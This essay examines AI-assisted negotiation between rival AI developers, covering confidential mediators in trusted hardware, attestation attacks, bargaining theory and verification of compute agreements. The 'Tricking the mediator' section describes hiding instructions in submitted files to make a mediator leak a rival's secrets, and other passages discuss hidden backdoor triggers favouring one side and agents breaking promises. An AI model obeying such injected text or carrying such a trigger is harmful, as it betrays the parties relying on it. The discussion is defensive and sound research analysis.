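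Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, warned against simply asking a language model for advice. Negotiators keep changing their positions in response to each other, they misrepresent what they want, and success is hard to define when many parties take part. MOVE 37 plans to develop methods for evaluating its tools, but the team reported no measured results at the panel.

CSIS and the Doha Forum, an international policy conference, collected the views of more than 45 mediators and technology experts at a workshop. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports that mediators feel most pressed by fragmented information and the number of actors in modern conflicts. AI could help with both. The participants also worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. CSIS recommends starting with a single narrow pilot of a scenario simulation tool that the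 mediator controls.

The most reliable figures on tools of this kind come from legal work. In a benchmark cited in slides published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, the best AI tool scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents, and lawyers scored 70.1%. On summarising, the scores were 77.2% and 50.3%. But lawyers did better at marking up and revising contracts, scoring 79.7% against 65.0% for the best AI tool. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. The slides describe the evidence as mixed for strategic tasks and unfavourable for tasks that depend on empathy or culture.

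These results match researchers' hopes for AI in climate diplomacy. The Academy for International Affairs NRW's *AI use in international climate negotiations* describes the work of Yi hyun Kang, who sees promise in using AI to evaluate long documents and write summaries. This would make a small delegation better informed, but it would help two AI superpowers less, because they already have large staffs and lack trust in each other.

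### Obstacles to official use

Mediators raise confidentiality more often than any other concern about AI, according to *The Role of AI in Mediation* by CEDR, a mediation body. CEDR warns that uploading confidential material to a tool like ChatGPT can expose it. It recommends removing identifying details, running the AI on private systems, and getting the parties' consent. Removing names would achieve little in talks between two leading developers, since anyone could guess whose position the text described. When governments negotiate about AI itself, a diplomat who types a fallback position into a commercial chatbot may be giving it to a company that the treaty is supposed to restrain.

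A private system would reduce that risk, but it would not make the model's advice neutral. WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 report by NPR, describes a CSIS study that put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises to eight models. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini chose escalation much more often, in up to 45%. The models also tended to recommend tougher policies to imaginary diplomats from the United States, Britain or France than to those from Russia or China. These models are now out of date, but an AI mediator with a similar bias could give two rivals different advice about the same crisis.

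The Pentagon has funded the Futures Lab's work on AI, which could make other governments as wary of it as developing countries were of MIT's seabed model. That wariness would be harder to overcome with a language model, because delegations could check the MIT model's assumptions, whereas Jensen told NPR that it is "really difficult to know why" a language model reaches a given result. Users can also steer a language model easily. In the Ukraine drafts, the researchers got terms that favoured Ukraine just by asking for them, so a rival would want to know what else the operator had asked for.

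Unequal information could also bias a tool. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that the United States publishes much more about itself than its adversaries do. A tool that relies on public documents would therefore probably predict the American position in AI talks better than the Chinese one, which would help China more than the United States if both used it.

Some errors by AI tools are easy to catch. When Jensen's team asked a model about "deterrence in the Arctic", the response treated deterrence as law enforcement and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Plausible errors are more dangerous because users are less likely to notice them. Robyn Scott, who runs the training company Apolitical, warned the MOVE 37 panel that people stop checking a tool once it is usually right. She also presented a survey of 5,000 public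 servants in which more than 90% saw great possibilities for AI in government, but only 26% said they understood their country's ethical rules for it. She added that most government AI pilots lack systematic evaluation.

Foreign ministries have begun by using AI for safer tasks. NPR reported in 2025 that ministries around the world were using it for routine work such as speech-writing. The US State and Defense departments were running experiments, and Britain was exploring the use of AI to plan negotiation scenarios.

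Businesses have gone further. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* describes a bot that operates in several countries and has closed most of its negotiations, with modest savings. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, says companies that adopt such systems early gain an advantage, but warns that general-purpose models still give generic and sometimes wrong advice.

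Forethought expects diplomats to adopt AI negotiation tools more slowly than businesses. A company with hundreds of suppliers can let a bot negotiate some of the contracts, compare the prices, and stop if the results are poor. A foreign ministry may negotiate only one treaty on advanced AI, and it can't rerun the talks without the tool to see what difference the tool made.

A ministry could practise using an AI tool on less sensitive negotiations, but it would have to start early. Mark Freeman of the Institute for Integrated Transitions, which works on conflict resolution, told NPR that negotiators often have only a short time to help before a conflict hardens. He favours quick framework agreements that leave the details for later, and thinks AI could speed them up. If a new AI model suddenly made a pause urgent, a ministry that had never used such a tool would have to trust it without knowing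 what mistakes it made.

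## A confidential AI mediator between two developers

Two AI developers discussing a slowdown would each want to hide their plans from the other, and neither could safely type them into a commercial chatbot. One proposed solution is an AI mediator that runs where nobody can watch it and erases what it has read. Nobody has tested this in talks between AI developers. So far, it is supported only by economic theory and by experiments that used small models or simulated the security.

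Developers A and B could start by agreeing on the mediator's software, including a language model, its instructions and the form its answers may take. They would then load the software into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that runs code shielded from the computer's owner and can prove which code it ran. After checking the proof, each developer would send encrypted files that only the protected program can open. A's files might contain its training schedule, latest test results and the worst terms it would accept. The mediator would read both sets of files and search for a joint slowdown that both developers would prefer to racing. It would then send both of them the same proposal, or report that no deal exists, and delete the files.

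Engineers call the proof attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how it works. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Developer A sends the processor a new random number, and the processor signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key protected by the hardware. A checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. The random number shows that the signature isn't a copy of an old one.

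If the hardware is sound, A now knows that a genuine chip is running the approved program, including its instruction to delete the files. But A doesn't know whether the program is fair or whether B's files are true.

### Selling a secret without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) makes the economic argument for bargaining inside a TEE. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but an investor who has seen it can copy it without paying. The paper's example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. He revealed his clock to the officials who had promised a reward, and they kept him waiting for forty years.

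In the proposed design, the inventor's AI delegate shows the invention to the investor's delegate inside the TEE. If the delegates agree on a price, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. Suppose the invention is worth 80 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without protection, the inventor keeps the invention secret and gets 40, while the investor gets nothing. With protection, they share the extra 40 equally, so the inventor gets 60 and the investor 20.

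Because real TEEs are not perfectly secure, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that no small group can read it. Their final formula implies that this arrangement can protect a secret worth up to $21 billion if three providers would have to collude, each has a 50% chance of being detected, and detection costs each of them $1 billion. With a single provider, the limit is $1 billion. An earlier line in the same derivation treats detection differently and would reduce the three-provider limit to about $430 million, so the formula is at best a rough guide. It also assumes that providers fear the penalty, but a provider acting on a government's orders might not, and a lead in AI could be worth more than any fine.

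AI delegates may also fail to use the protection well. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's delegate in 2,000 runs, none of them in a real TEE, and scored how much each model revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt told the models they had no protection and 0.45 when it told them they were in a TEE. When a tool also reported a valid attestation, the average barely rose, to 0.47, but when it reported a failed one, the average fell to 0.09.

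Individual models reacted to a valid attestation in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less. Bottazzi and Park also gave AI players of Diplomacy a protected channel for secret pacts, and the players formed fewer and weaker alliances. A delegate that believes any security claim in its prompt is easy to fool, so developers should have ordinary software check the attestation before any secrets are shared.

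### Why the mediator would be a language model

Instead of two delegates, a single shared model could act as the trusted third party, as *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) argues. Cryptography can already answer simple questions about secrets without revealing them. For example, two millionaires can find out who is richer, and two developers could use the same method to find out whether one's highest offer exceeds the other's lowest demand.

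To use this method, cryptographers must turn the question into an exact calculation, which is hard for a question such as whether B's exemption for safety research would let it keep training its next model. A language model can read the clause and B's research plans and give an answer. Running the model under cryptography is possible but very slow. Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 300-token proposal would take about 25 hours. In earlier benchmarks, running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) added less than 7% overhead.

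Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for such a model. It must keep no memory of what it reads, the system around it must strictly control what goes in and out, and the model must be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. They acknowledge that developers can meet these conditions only partly today, and that the guarantees are weaker than a mathematical proof. In one of their examples, which is close to a race between developers, research groups would submit lists of their current projects, and each would learn only whether another group was working on the same thing.

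In another test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when checking solutions to a puzzle in which neighbouring points on a network must have different colours, although it more often wrote correct code to check them. That model is now old, but a mediator should probably still leave arithmetic to ordinary software and use the language model to read documents.

Duddu and He say they have built the first working system of this kind. It runs models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, on one Nvidia H100 chip. The system answers questions about private documents, finds what private lists have in common, and searches private databases, but it doesn't negotiate.

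### Deals that even a perfect mediator must miss

Secrecy protects what the developers tell the mediator, but doesn't make them tell the truth. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, and neither can be sure that a deal exists, no voluntary procedure can find every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money. Forethought probably had this result in mind when it warned that parties will sometimes do best by misleading a mediator.

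In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6. The best voluntary procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and its average gain is 9/64, about 84% of that maximum. The 44% of worthwhile trades it misses are the ones with the smallest gains.

The two companies in the first section could miss a deal that would benefit both. One would pause for six months in return for computing time worth at least $40 million, and the other would pay up to $60 million. Suppose each thinks the other's limit could be anything up to $100 million, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits they report. In the standard solution to this game, the company selling the pause reports two-thirds of its true limit plus $25 million, or $51.7 million.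 The buyer reports two-thirds of its limit plus $8.3 million, or $48.3 million. Because the seller's reported minimum is higher than the buyer's reported maximum, the mediator reports that no deal exists, although each company would have gained $10 million at a price of $50 million.

The mediator could make honest reporting each company's best strategy by making these adjustments itself. The companies would then truthfully report $40 million and $60 million, but the mediator would still have to refuse them a deal. If it approved every worthwhile deal, companies would go back to exaggerating. A human mediator might well make an exception, but a program in a TEE can't, and attestation lets both companies confirm this beforehand.

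A simpler rule is to fix the price at $50 million in advance and ask each company privately whether it accepts. Neither can gain by lying, because its answer doesn't affect the price. On average this rule captures 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%, but in this case it leads to the deal.

### What checkable documents add

The theorem applies only when the parties doubt that a deal exists, and documents can sometimes remove that doubt. Suppose the mediator can confirm from the companies' accounts that a pause would cost the first company between $35 million and $45 million and be worth between $55 million and $65 million to the second. Any price from $45 million to $55 million then suits both, whatever their exact limits. Statements alone can't remove the doubt, because either company could misstate its limit.

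Companies may withhold documents that weaken their case. A company selling a pause wants its costs to look high, so it would rather not show its accounts if its costs are low. But the mediator can treat missing accounts as a sign of low costs. A company with the highest possible costs will then show its accounts so that it isn't mistaken for one with lower costs. The company with the next-highest costs then has the same reason to show its own, and so on. Only the company with the lowest costs gains nothing by showing its accounts, and the mediator can infer its costs if it withholds them.

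This works only for documents the mediator knows must exist. It can ask for accounts that every company keeps, but not for the records of a data centre it has never heard of. Accounts also can't show how much a company's leaders fear losing the race, which may affect their limits more than the cost of a delay.

The TEE is valuable here because developers would not show a rival these documents in the open. The same is true of the inventor's sale, where the investor's delegate examines the invention itself instead of relying on a description. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate how even a provably true description can mislead with the example of a buyer who is promised a machine that lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant.

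### False files and forged proofs

Attestation can show which files the mediator read, but a developer could have forged them. Duddu and He's system signs a fingerprint of each file, so an inspector who later obtained the real accounts could show that the developer had submitted different ones. That deters forgery only if the developer expects an inspection.

It would be safer to produce the evidence inside the TEE. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a developer loads its model into a TEE, an auditor loads the tests, and the hardware signs the results. Neither has to give the other its model or tests. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A mediator could use signed results to judge how dangerous each developer's model is. But a developer could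 submit last year's model and hide its best one. Claims about computing power are also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using TEEs to verify AI workloads for regulators or treaties still needs research and development.

The attestation may also be false. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that hobbyists with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment could steal the key used to sign its attestations. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack worked on a fully updated Intel system and let the researchers sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection. If A hosted the mediator, A's engineers might therefore be able to read B's files while B received an attestation that looked valid.

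Intel and AMD say these products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Shumailov and colleagues had also warned that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in their memory confidential, a weakness that the newer Blackwell chips address. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that protects the model and its data both in memory and on the links between chips. But users of that system still rely partly on the kind of Intel attestation that Chuang and colleagues forged.

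The best reply is to control where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check its location or accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements from organisations as a defence against physical attacks. Two developers could go further by buying a server together, keeping it at a neutral site and posting guards from both companies. This would cost far less than a six-month pause, but the developers would again be relying on people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users of a cloud service must trust its operator to protect the hardware. Some operators are not neutral. Google, for example, sells confidential computing and also develops Gemini.

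### Whose model should mediate?

The developers with the most to negotiate about may also have the best models, but neither would want to confide in a model its rival had trained, because the rival could have taught it to favour one side in ways that testers would struggle to detect. The model's owner would also have to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that outsiders could check. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service for their models.

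An open model from a third party avoids some of these problems. Both developers can download it, test it and confirm through attestation that the mediator runs the same version. Shumailov and colleagues argue that full attestation in a TEE effectively requires an open model. But a developer with its own copy can also try out different wordings in private until it finds one that shifts the result in its favour.

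Developers could test for bias by running the mediator on thousands of invented cases, then running them again with the two sides' names and positions swapped. A fair mediator should swap the terms too. This would catch a general preference for one company, but not a hidden trigger that changed the model's behaviour only when it read a certain phrase. To guard against that, each developer could supply its own mediator, and the TEE could release a proposal only if both mediators approved it. A biased model could not then impose a bad deal, though it could still block a good one.

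### Tricking the mediator

A developer could also hide instructions in its files, as the agent Inject+Voss did in its messages in the MIT competition. The instructions might tell the mediator to copy the rival's training schedule into its answer. Duddu and He tested such attacks with questions designed to extract names, places, dates and other private details. Without defences, the models leaked something in 49% to 100% of their answers. Leaks fell to 4% or less after they trained the models to resist and added a second model that checked every answer and rewrote any that seemed to contain a secret.

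The true rate is probably higher, because the test counted only secrets that an automatic detector labelled. It also left out questions whose correct answer was a secret. A mediator's task is harder because its proposal must depend on both sides' limits without revealing them.

A stricter defence is to restrict what the mediator can send. Shumailov and colleagues suggest fixing the permitted answers in advance, such as "yes" and "no". Two developers could allow the mediator to propose only deals that combine a pause of three, six or nine months, one of four limits on training runs, and one of five payments. With "no deal", that makes 61 possible answers, far too few to convey a stolen training schedule. The mediator's response time could also leak information, because longer answers take longer to write. Duddu and He's system therefore pads every answer to the same length.

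Hidden instructions could still push the mediator towards a nine-month pause when six months would be fairer. Ordinary software can limit this damage by rejecting any proposal outside the bounds each developer has set. Stephenson and colleagues found that a similar cap on a buyer's spending helps when its delegate makes mistakes. In their example, the buyer with the cap could tolerate payment errors 50% larger before it stopped gaining from the arrangement. But such limits can't stop a manipulator from winning the best terms within them.

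### What the answer gives away

Even if nothing leaks, the proposed price can reveal the other company's limit. Suppose both companies report their limits honestly and the mediator proposes the midpoint, $50 million. The first company can double that figure, subtract its own limit of $40 million, and learn that the other would have paid $60 million. If the price had been fixed at $50 million in advance, the first company would learn only that the other would pay at least that much. This added privacy is a good reason to accept the smaller average gain from a fixed price.

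If the first company accepts the fixed price and the mediator reports no deal, the first company still learns that the other's limit is below $50 million. A company that came back with a different price each time could narrow the other's limit from a $100 million range to a range of less than $1 million with seven yes-or-no answers. A mediator with no memory would not detect the repetition, so separate software would have to count the attempts and stop them.

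Technical terms in an agreement can reveal more than prices do. Stephenson and colleagues point out that just knowing something is possible can help a rival. During the Second World War, for example, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. If a mediator proposed a ban on one unusual training method, the developer that was behind might guess that the leader had made it work. Before submitting any files, the developers could agree on a public list of terms that the mediator must choose from. That would hide the method, but terms that favoured one side could still reveal who was ahead, and knowing that can make a race more dangerous.

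### Why the deal may still break

The design addresses the problem of private information. If the hardware stayed secure, two developers could explore a slowdown without showing each other their plans, and failed talks would reveal much less than they do now. The mediator would still miss some deals, but without it the developers might not dare to look for any.

The mediator helps much less with the commitment problem. In the inventor's sale, the program holds both the invention and the payment, so it can exchange them at the same moment and neither side can cheat. It can't hold a six-month pause and exchange it for payment in the same way. It could release the payment in monthly instalments, but someone would have to tell it whether the pause was still going on.

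In the earlier race with lower risks, each developer would therefore still gain by breaking the deal. When the risks are higher, signed test results could help by showing each developer that its rival also has reason to be afraid, but a developer that planned to cheat could submit the same results.

Deleting the files also makes cheating harder to prove. If B suspects in month four that A is training in secret, A's original schedule might show what A was planning when it signed, but the mediator no longer has it. The developers could keep the signed fingerprints of their files, but an inspector could use A's fingerprint only if A handed over the schedule to compare with it.

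## Checking compliance and making promises binding

Rivals who agree to a pause could make it last by checking on each other often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, or by making promises they cannot break. AI systems might help with both.

### How much detection is enough

In the earlier race with lower risks, each developer expected 54 points if both slowed down, 63 if it raced alone and 42 if both raced. Suppose A signs a joint slowdown with B and then races in secret. With probability d, B catches A early enough to start racing on equal terms. A can then expect 42d + 63(1 − d), or 63 − 21d. A does at least as well by keeping the deal if d is at least 9/21, or about 43%, so inspectors could deter cheating even if they missed more than half of all violations.

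B's response is believable because once A is racing, B gets 42 by racing too and only 27 by standing still. The harder condition to meet is that B must detect A's racing in time. Suppose B is certain to detect it eventually, but A has built up a lead by then. If both race from that point, with the usual 30% chance of catastrophe, and A wins with probability w, A can expect 0.7 × (100w + 20(1 − w)). This exceeds 54 once w is above about 71%, so even certain detection fails to deter A if its head start gives it a better chance than that. B has to find the evidence, decide that it isn't a mistake, and restart its own programme before A gets that far ahead.

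In *Part III* of a series on hardware for governing AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar figure with a simpler model. They value a working agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and both losing and a catastrophe at 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 56%, and the catastrophe risk would have to be about 33% to bring the limit back to 75%. They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than their model suggests.

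### What inspectors can already do

Most plans for checking compliance start with chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech system in which countries declare every data centre that holds AI chips and keep a shared registry of who owns the chips. Inspectors visit, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and install cameras so that nobody can secretly move chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up the registry, whistleblower protections and interviews with AI staff within a year.

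*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors could practise before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes ways to check whether exported American chips are where the buyer says they are, such as a live video tour in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The same methods could later support a wider agreement.

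New chips are easier to track than old ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those factories need, and three companies make the chips' fast memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But millions of chips were sold before anyone kept records of where they went.

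### Finding hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and concludes that finding undeclared chips is the part most likely to fail. How hard the chips are to find depends on the size of the site holding them, which the paper measures in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | Visible signs |
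|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooling units that are harder to tell from those on other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable outside cooling |

Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 chips or more. That figure comes from a single public analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips and possibly 100,000. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

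A hidden site matters more when the agreement sets a low limit on training. An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, a site with 10,000 of them would take about a month to carry out 10²⁵ operations, the training limit in one of the proposals. Two others set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would take almost eight years to reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets it at 10²⁴, which the site could reach in about three days. A lower limit rules out more of the dangerous training, but it also gives inspectors much less time to find a hidden site before it exceeds the limit.

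The limit would also have to fall over time. As methods become more efficient, developers need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model, so smaller and less visible sites become a threat. An agreement could slow this by restricting research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers, for example, a cap on AI-generated training data, which inspectors could check with AI-text detectors. It warns that negotiators may struggle to define which improvements in training data an agreement should forbid.

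### Checking what declared chips are doing

Chips in a declared data centre could still train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe one check in which the owner logs what its chips did, and a verifier reruns a random part of the work to see whether the results match the log. If the owner can account for nearly all of its chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available during a 180-day pause. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations uses about 7 million of them. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours, and the verifier would need somewhere to rerun the work that both sides trusted to keep it secret.

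A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text contains little data. But the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together, because they would need to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the owner's code.

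In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a more detailed check. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between the chips. The owner keeps the records, and the verifier receives only their hashes, or fingerprints. The verifier then picks records at random. The owner loads these into an isolated computer, which reruns the work and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose. To go undetected, a cheat has to escape every sample.

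Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres with parts already on sale, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built one at full scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two early trials. Amodo is building a pilot with network recorders on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing such methods on H100s against a government-funded team of attackers, which publishes its results even when the methods fail. Amodo has an interest in promoting its own field, and a rack is tiny compared with a data centre of 50,000 chips.

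*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart had been similarly hopeful, but thought most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research and development. If two governments wanted a pause this year, they would have to rely mainly on in-person inspections. A government that feared espionage might refuse to give inspectors the access they needed, even if it intended to keep the deal.

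### Hardware that enforces the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that could check and enforce the agreement. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip had been doing. It could also block certain work, such as training a model above an agreed size unless the model had passed a set of safety tests.

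Each chip would accept new rules only if all the major participating states, or a large share of them, had signed the change. A state could no longer abandon the agreement overnight, because it couldn't rewrite the rules on its own chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need one to two years to develop a version for existing chips, and about another year to produce and install it.

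The states would also have to make sure that nobody had weakened the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat altered 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the cheat altered only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. Random testing therefore works well against a secret training programme that needs thousands of chips, but poorly against a thief who needs only one weak device to steal a model.

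Aarne and Petrie think agreements would probably be more stable if they relied on hardware that only reports violations rather than hardware that blocks them. Suppose two parties, A and B, use chips that block violations, and A secretly finds a way around the restrictions. B's chips stay restricted, and even after B discovers the cheating, it may need months to unlock them. By then A's lead could be large enough to make the cheating worthwhile. If the chips only report violations, B can start racing as soon as it learns that A has cheated, so A gains less from cheating.

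But both sides would then have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden work. If the agreement broke down, the sudden race that followed could be more dangerous than the one the agreement had prevented. Reporting alone would also fail if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before its rival could react, though Aarne and Petrie don't think this is currently plausible. And it would fail if the rival learned of the cheating and did nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a violation, yet in the 43% calculation all of the deterrence comes from the response to it.

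### An auditor that reports only its findings

Many of these checks involve records that a developer would not show a rival, such as its code, training data and test results. Forethought's AI auditor is meant for such records. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar "evaluations bot" that two countries could build together to test each other's models. It would have full access to a model but reveal only a result that gave away no secrets. In 2024 they estimated that AI systems of this kind were one to four years away.

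During the six-month pause, an automated auditor could read A's training logs every week and tell B only that A has complied, that A has not complied, or that the logs are inconclusive. A human inspector who read the same logs could leave with knowledge of A's methods. Lawfare makes the related point that the parties can inspect every byte of a program but cannot get such guarantees about human inspectors.

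That advantage is smaller when the auditor is a language model. A and B can both confirm that they have the same model, but they cannot predict from its billions of parameters how it will react to logs that A has written to mislead it. Scher and Thiergart say such systems would need to become much harder to trick. The auditor can also check only what A hands over, so finding a hidden data centre would still require satellites and informants.

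Audits can also falsely accuse honest developers. If the auditor wrongly accuses a compliant developer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation over 26 weekly audits is 23%. Cankaya's system would screen millions of pieces of work a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms every day. If B started racing after each alarm, the deal would soon be over, but if B learned to ignore alarms, A could cheat and blame a malfunction.

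Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether an alarm was caused by technical error or deliberate cheating. This would protect honest developers, but every extra step would give a cheat more time to extend its lead. B could compromise by making limited preparations after the first alarm, such as reserving its chips, so that it could respond quickly if the investigation confirmed the cheating.

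### Programs that read each other

So far, people have had to notice a violation and decide what to do about it. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to act in a certain way if, and only if, the other party does something specified, could make the response automatic. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player hands over its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. In the race with lower risks, both developers could submit these two lines:

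```
If the other program is identical to this one, slow down.
Otherwise, race.
```

If both developers submit this program, each program finds an exact copy of itself and slows down, and both developers get 54. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 42. Neither developer can gain by switching to a different program, so the two-line program makes slowing down together stable in a game where each developer would otherwise race.

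The program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both race. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that copes with such differences. It has a small chance of cooperating outright, which here means slowing down. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies that program's choice. When two programs of this kind meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one of the simulations cooperates outright. Each level then copies that choice, so both programs slow down even if different people wrote them differently.

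AI delegates are computer programs, so in principle they could show each other their code, whereas human diplomats can't show each other their intentions. But Tennenholtz's result assumes that each player is bound by the program it submits. A trusted execution environment can prove that A's data centre is running the agreed program, but not that A has no other data centre. A state could also show its rival an honest delegate and then let someone else make the real decision. So programs that read each other's code can replace trust only where inspectors have already established what the programs control.

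### Contracts that AI agents wrote themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would use binding agreements if they had the chance. Two players crossed a board of red and blue squares, and each step used up a chip of the matching colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they needed each other's help. A player scored 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for every chip left over.

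In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's future steps, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On average, they failed to pay 32% of the promises that came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

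The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In the most successful version, a separate language model turned the agreed terms into a short structured file listing who would pay for which square. If both players accepted it, the game carried out the payments automatically, and any player who couldn't pay scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

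On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the structured contract, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and a model interpreted it during play. Both kinds of contract usually covered too few squares, so the players still needed to trade. With ordinary-language contracts they proposed fewer trades, often because they mistakenly thought the contract was enough. Developers who negotiate in ordinary language should perhaps have software translate their terms into exact rules and show them the result before they sign.

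Contracts helped weaker players most. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, the structured contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A contract could therefore help a laggard in a race, but a leader that expected to gain nothing from it would have little reason to sign. In another version, players could promise each other points instead of steps. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers then ended 7.4 points ahead on average, so a binding contract can also enforce an unequal bargain.

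The experiment was small, with most models playing each board only once under each type of contract. None of the models was among today's strongest, and all of them knew the rules and could see the whole board. Most importantly, the game itself enforced the contracts. The results suggest that AI agents can write useful commitments when someone else enforces them, but the experiment doesn't show who would enforce commitments between two rival states.

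### What would bind a state?

A state can switch off its AI delegate, replace it, or ignore what the delegate signed. To bind the state, an agreement therefore has to rely on something the state doesn't control, such as chips whose rules can't be changed without a foreign signature, or property that someone else holds.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that a leading state could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little influence. The state could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promises. If it broke its promises, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

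A deposit like this reduces the need for detection. In the race with lower risks, compared with keeping the deal, A gains 9 points if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 12 if B catches it in time. If A also forfeits a deposit worth F points when caught, it no longer gains on average by cheating once d × (21 + F) reaches 9, where d is the chance that B catches it in time. With a deposit worth 24 points, a 20% chance of detection is enough. But this assumes that the deposit keeps its value. A state that wins the race might become so rich that losing the chips hardly matters, or so powerful that it can take them back by force. The host could reduce the second danger by being ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack.

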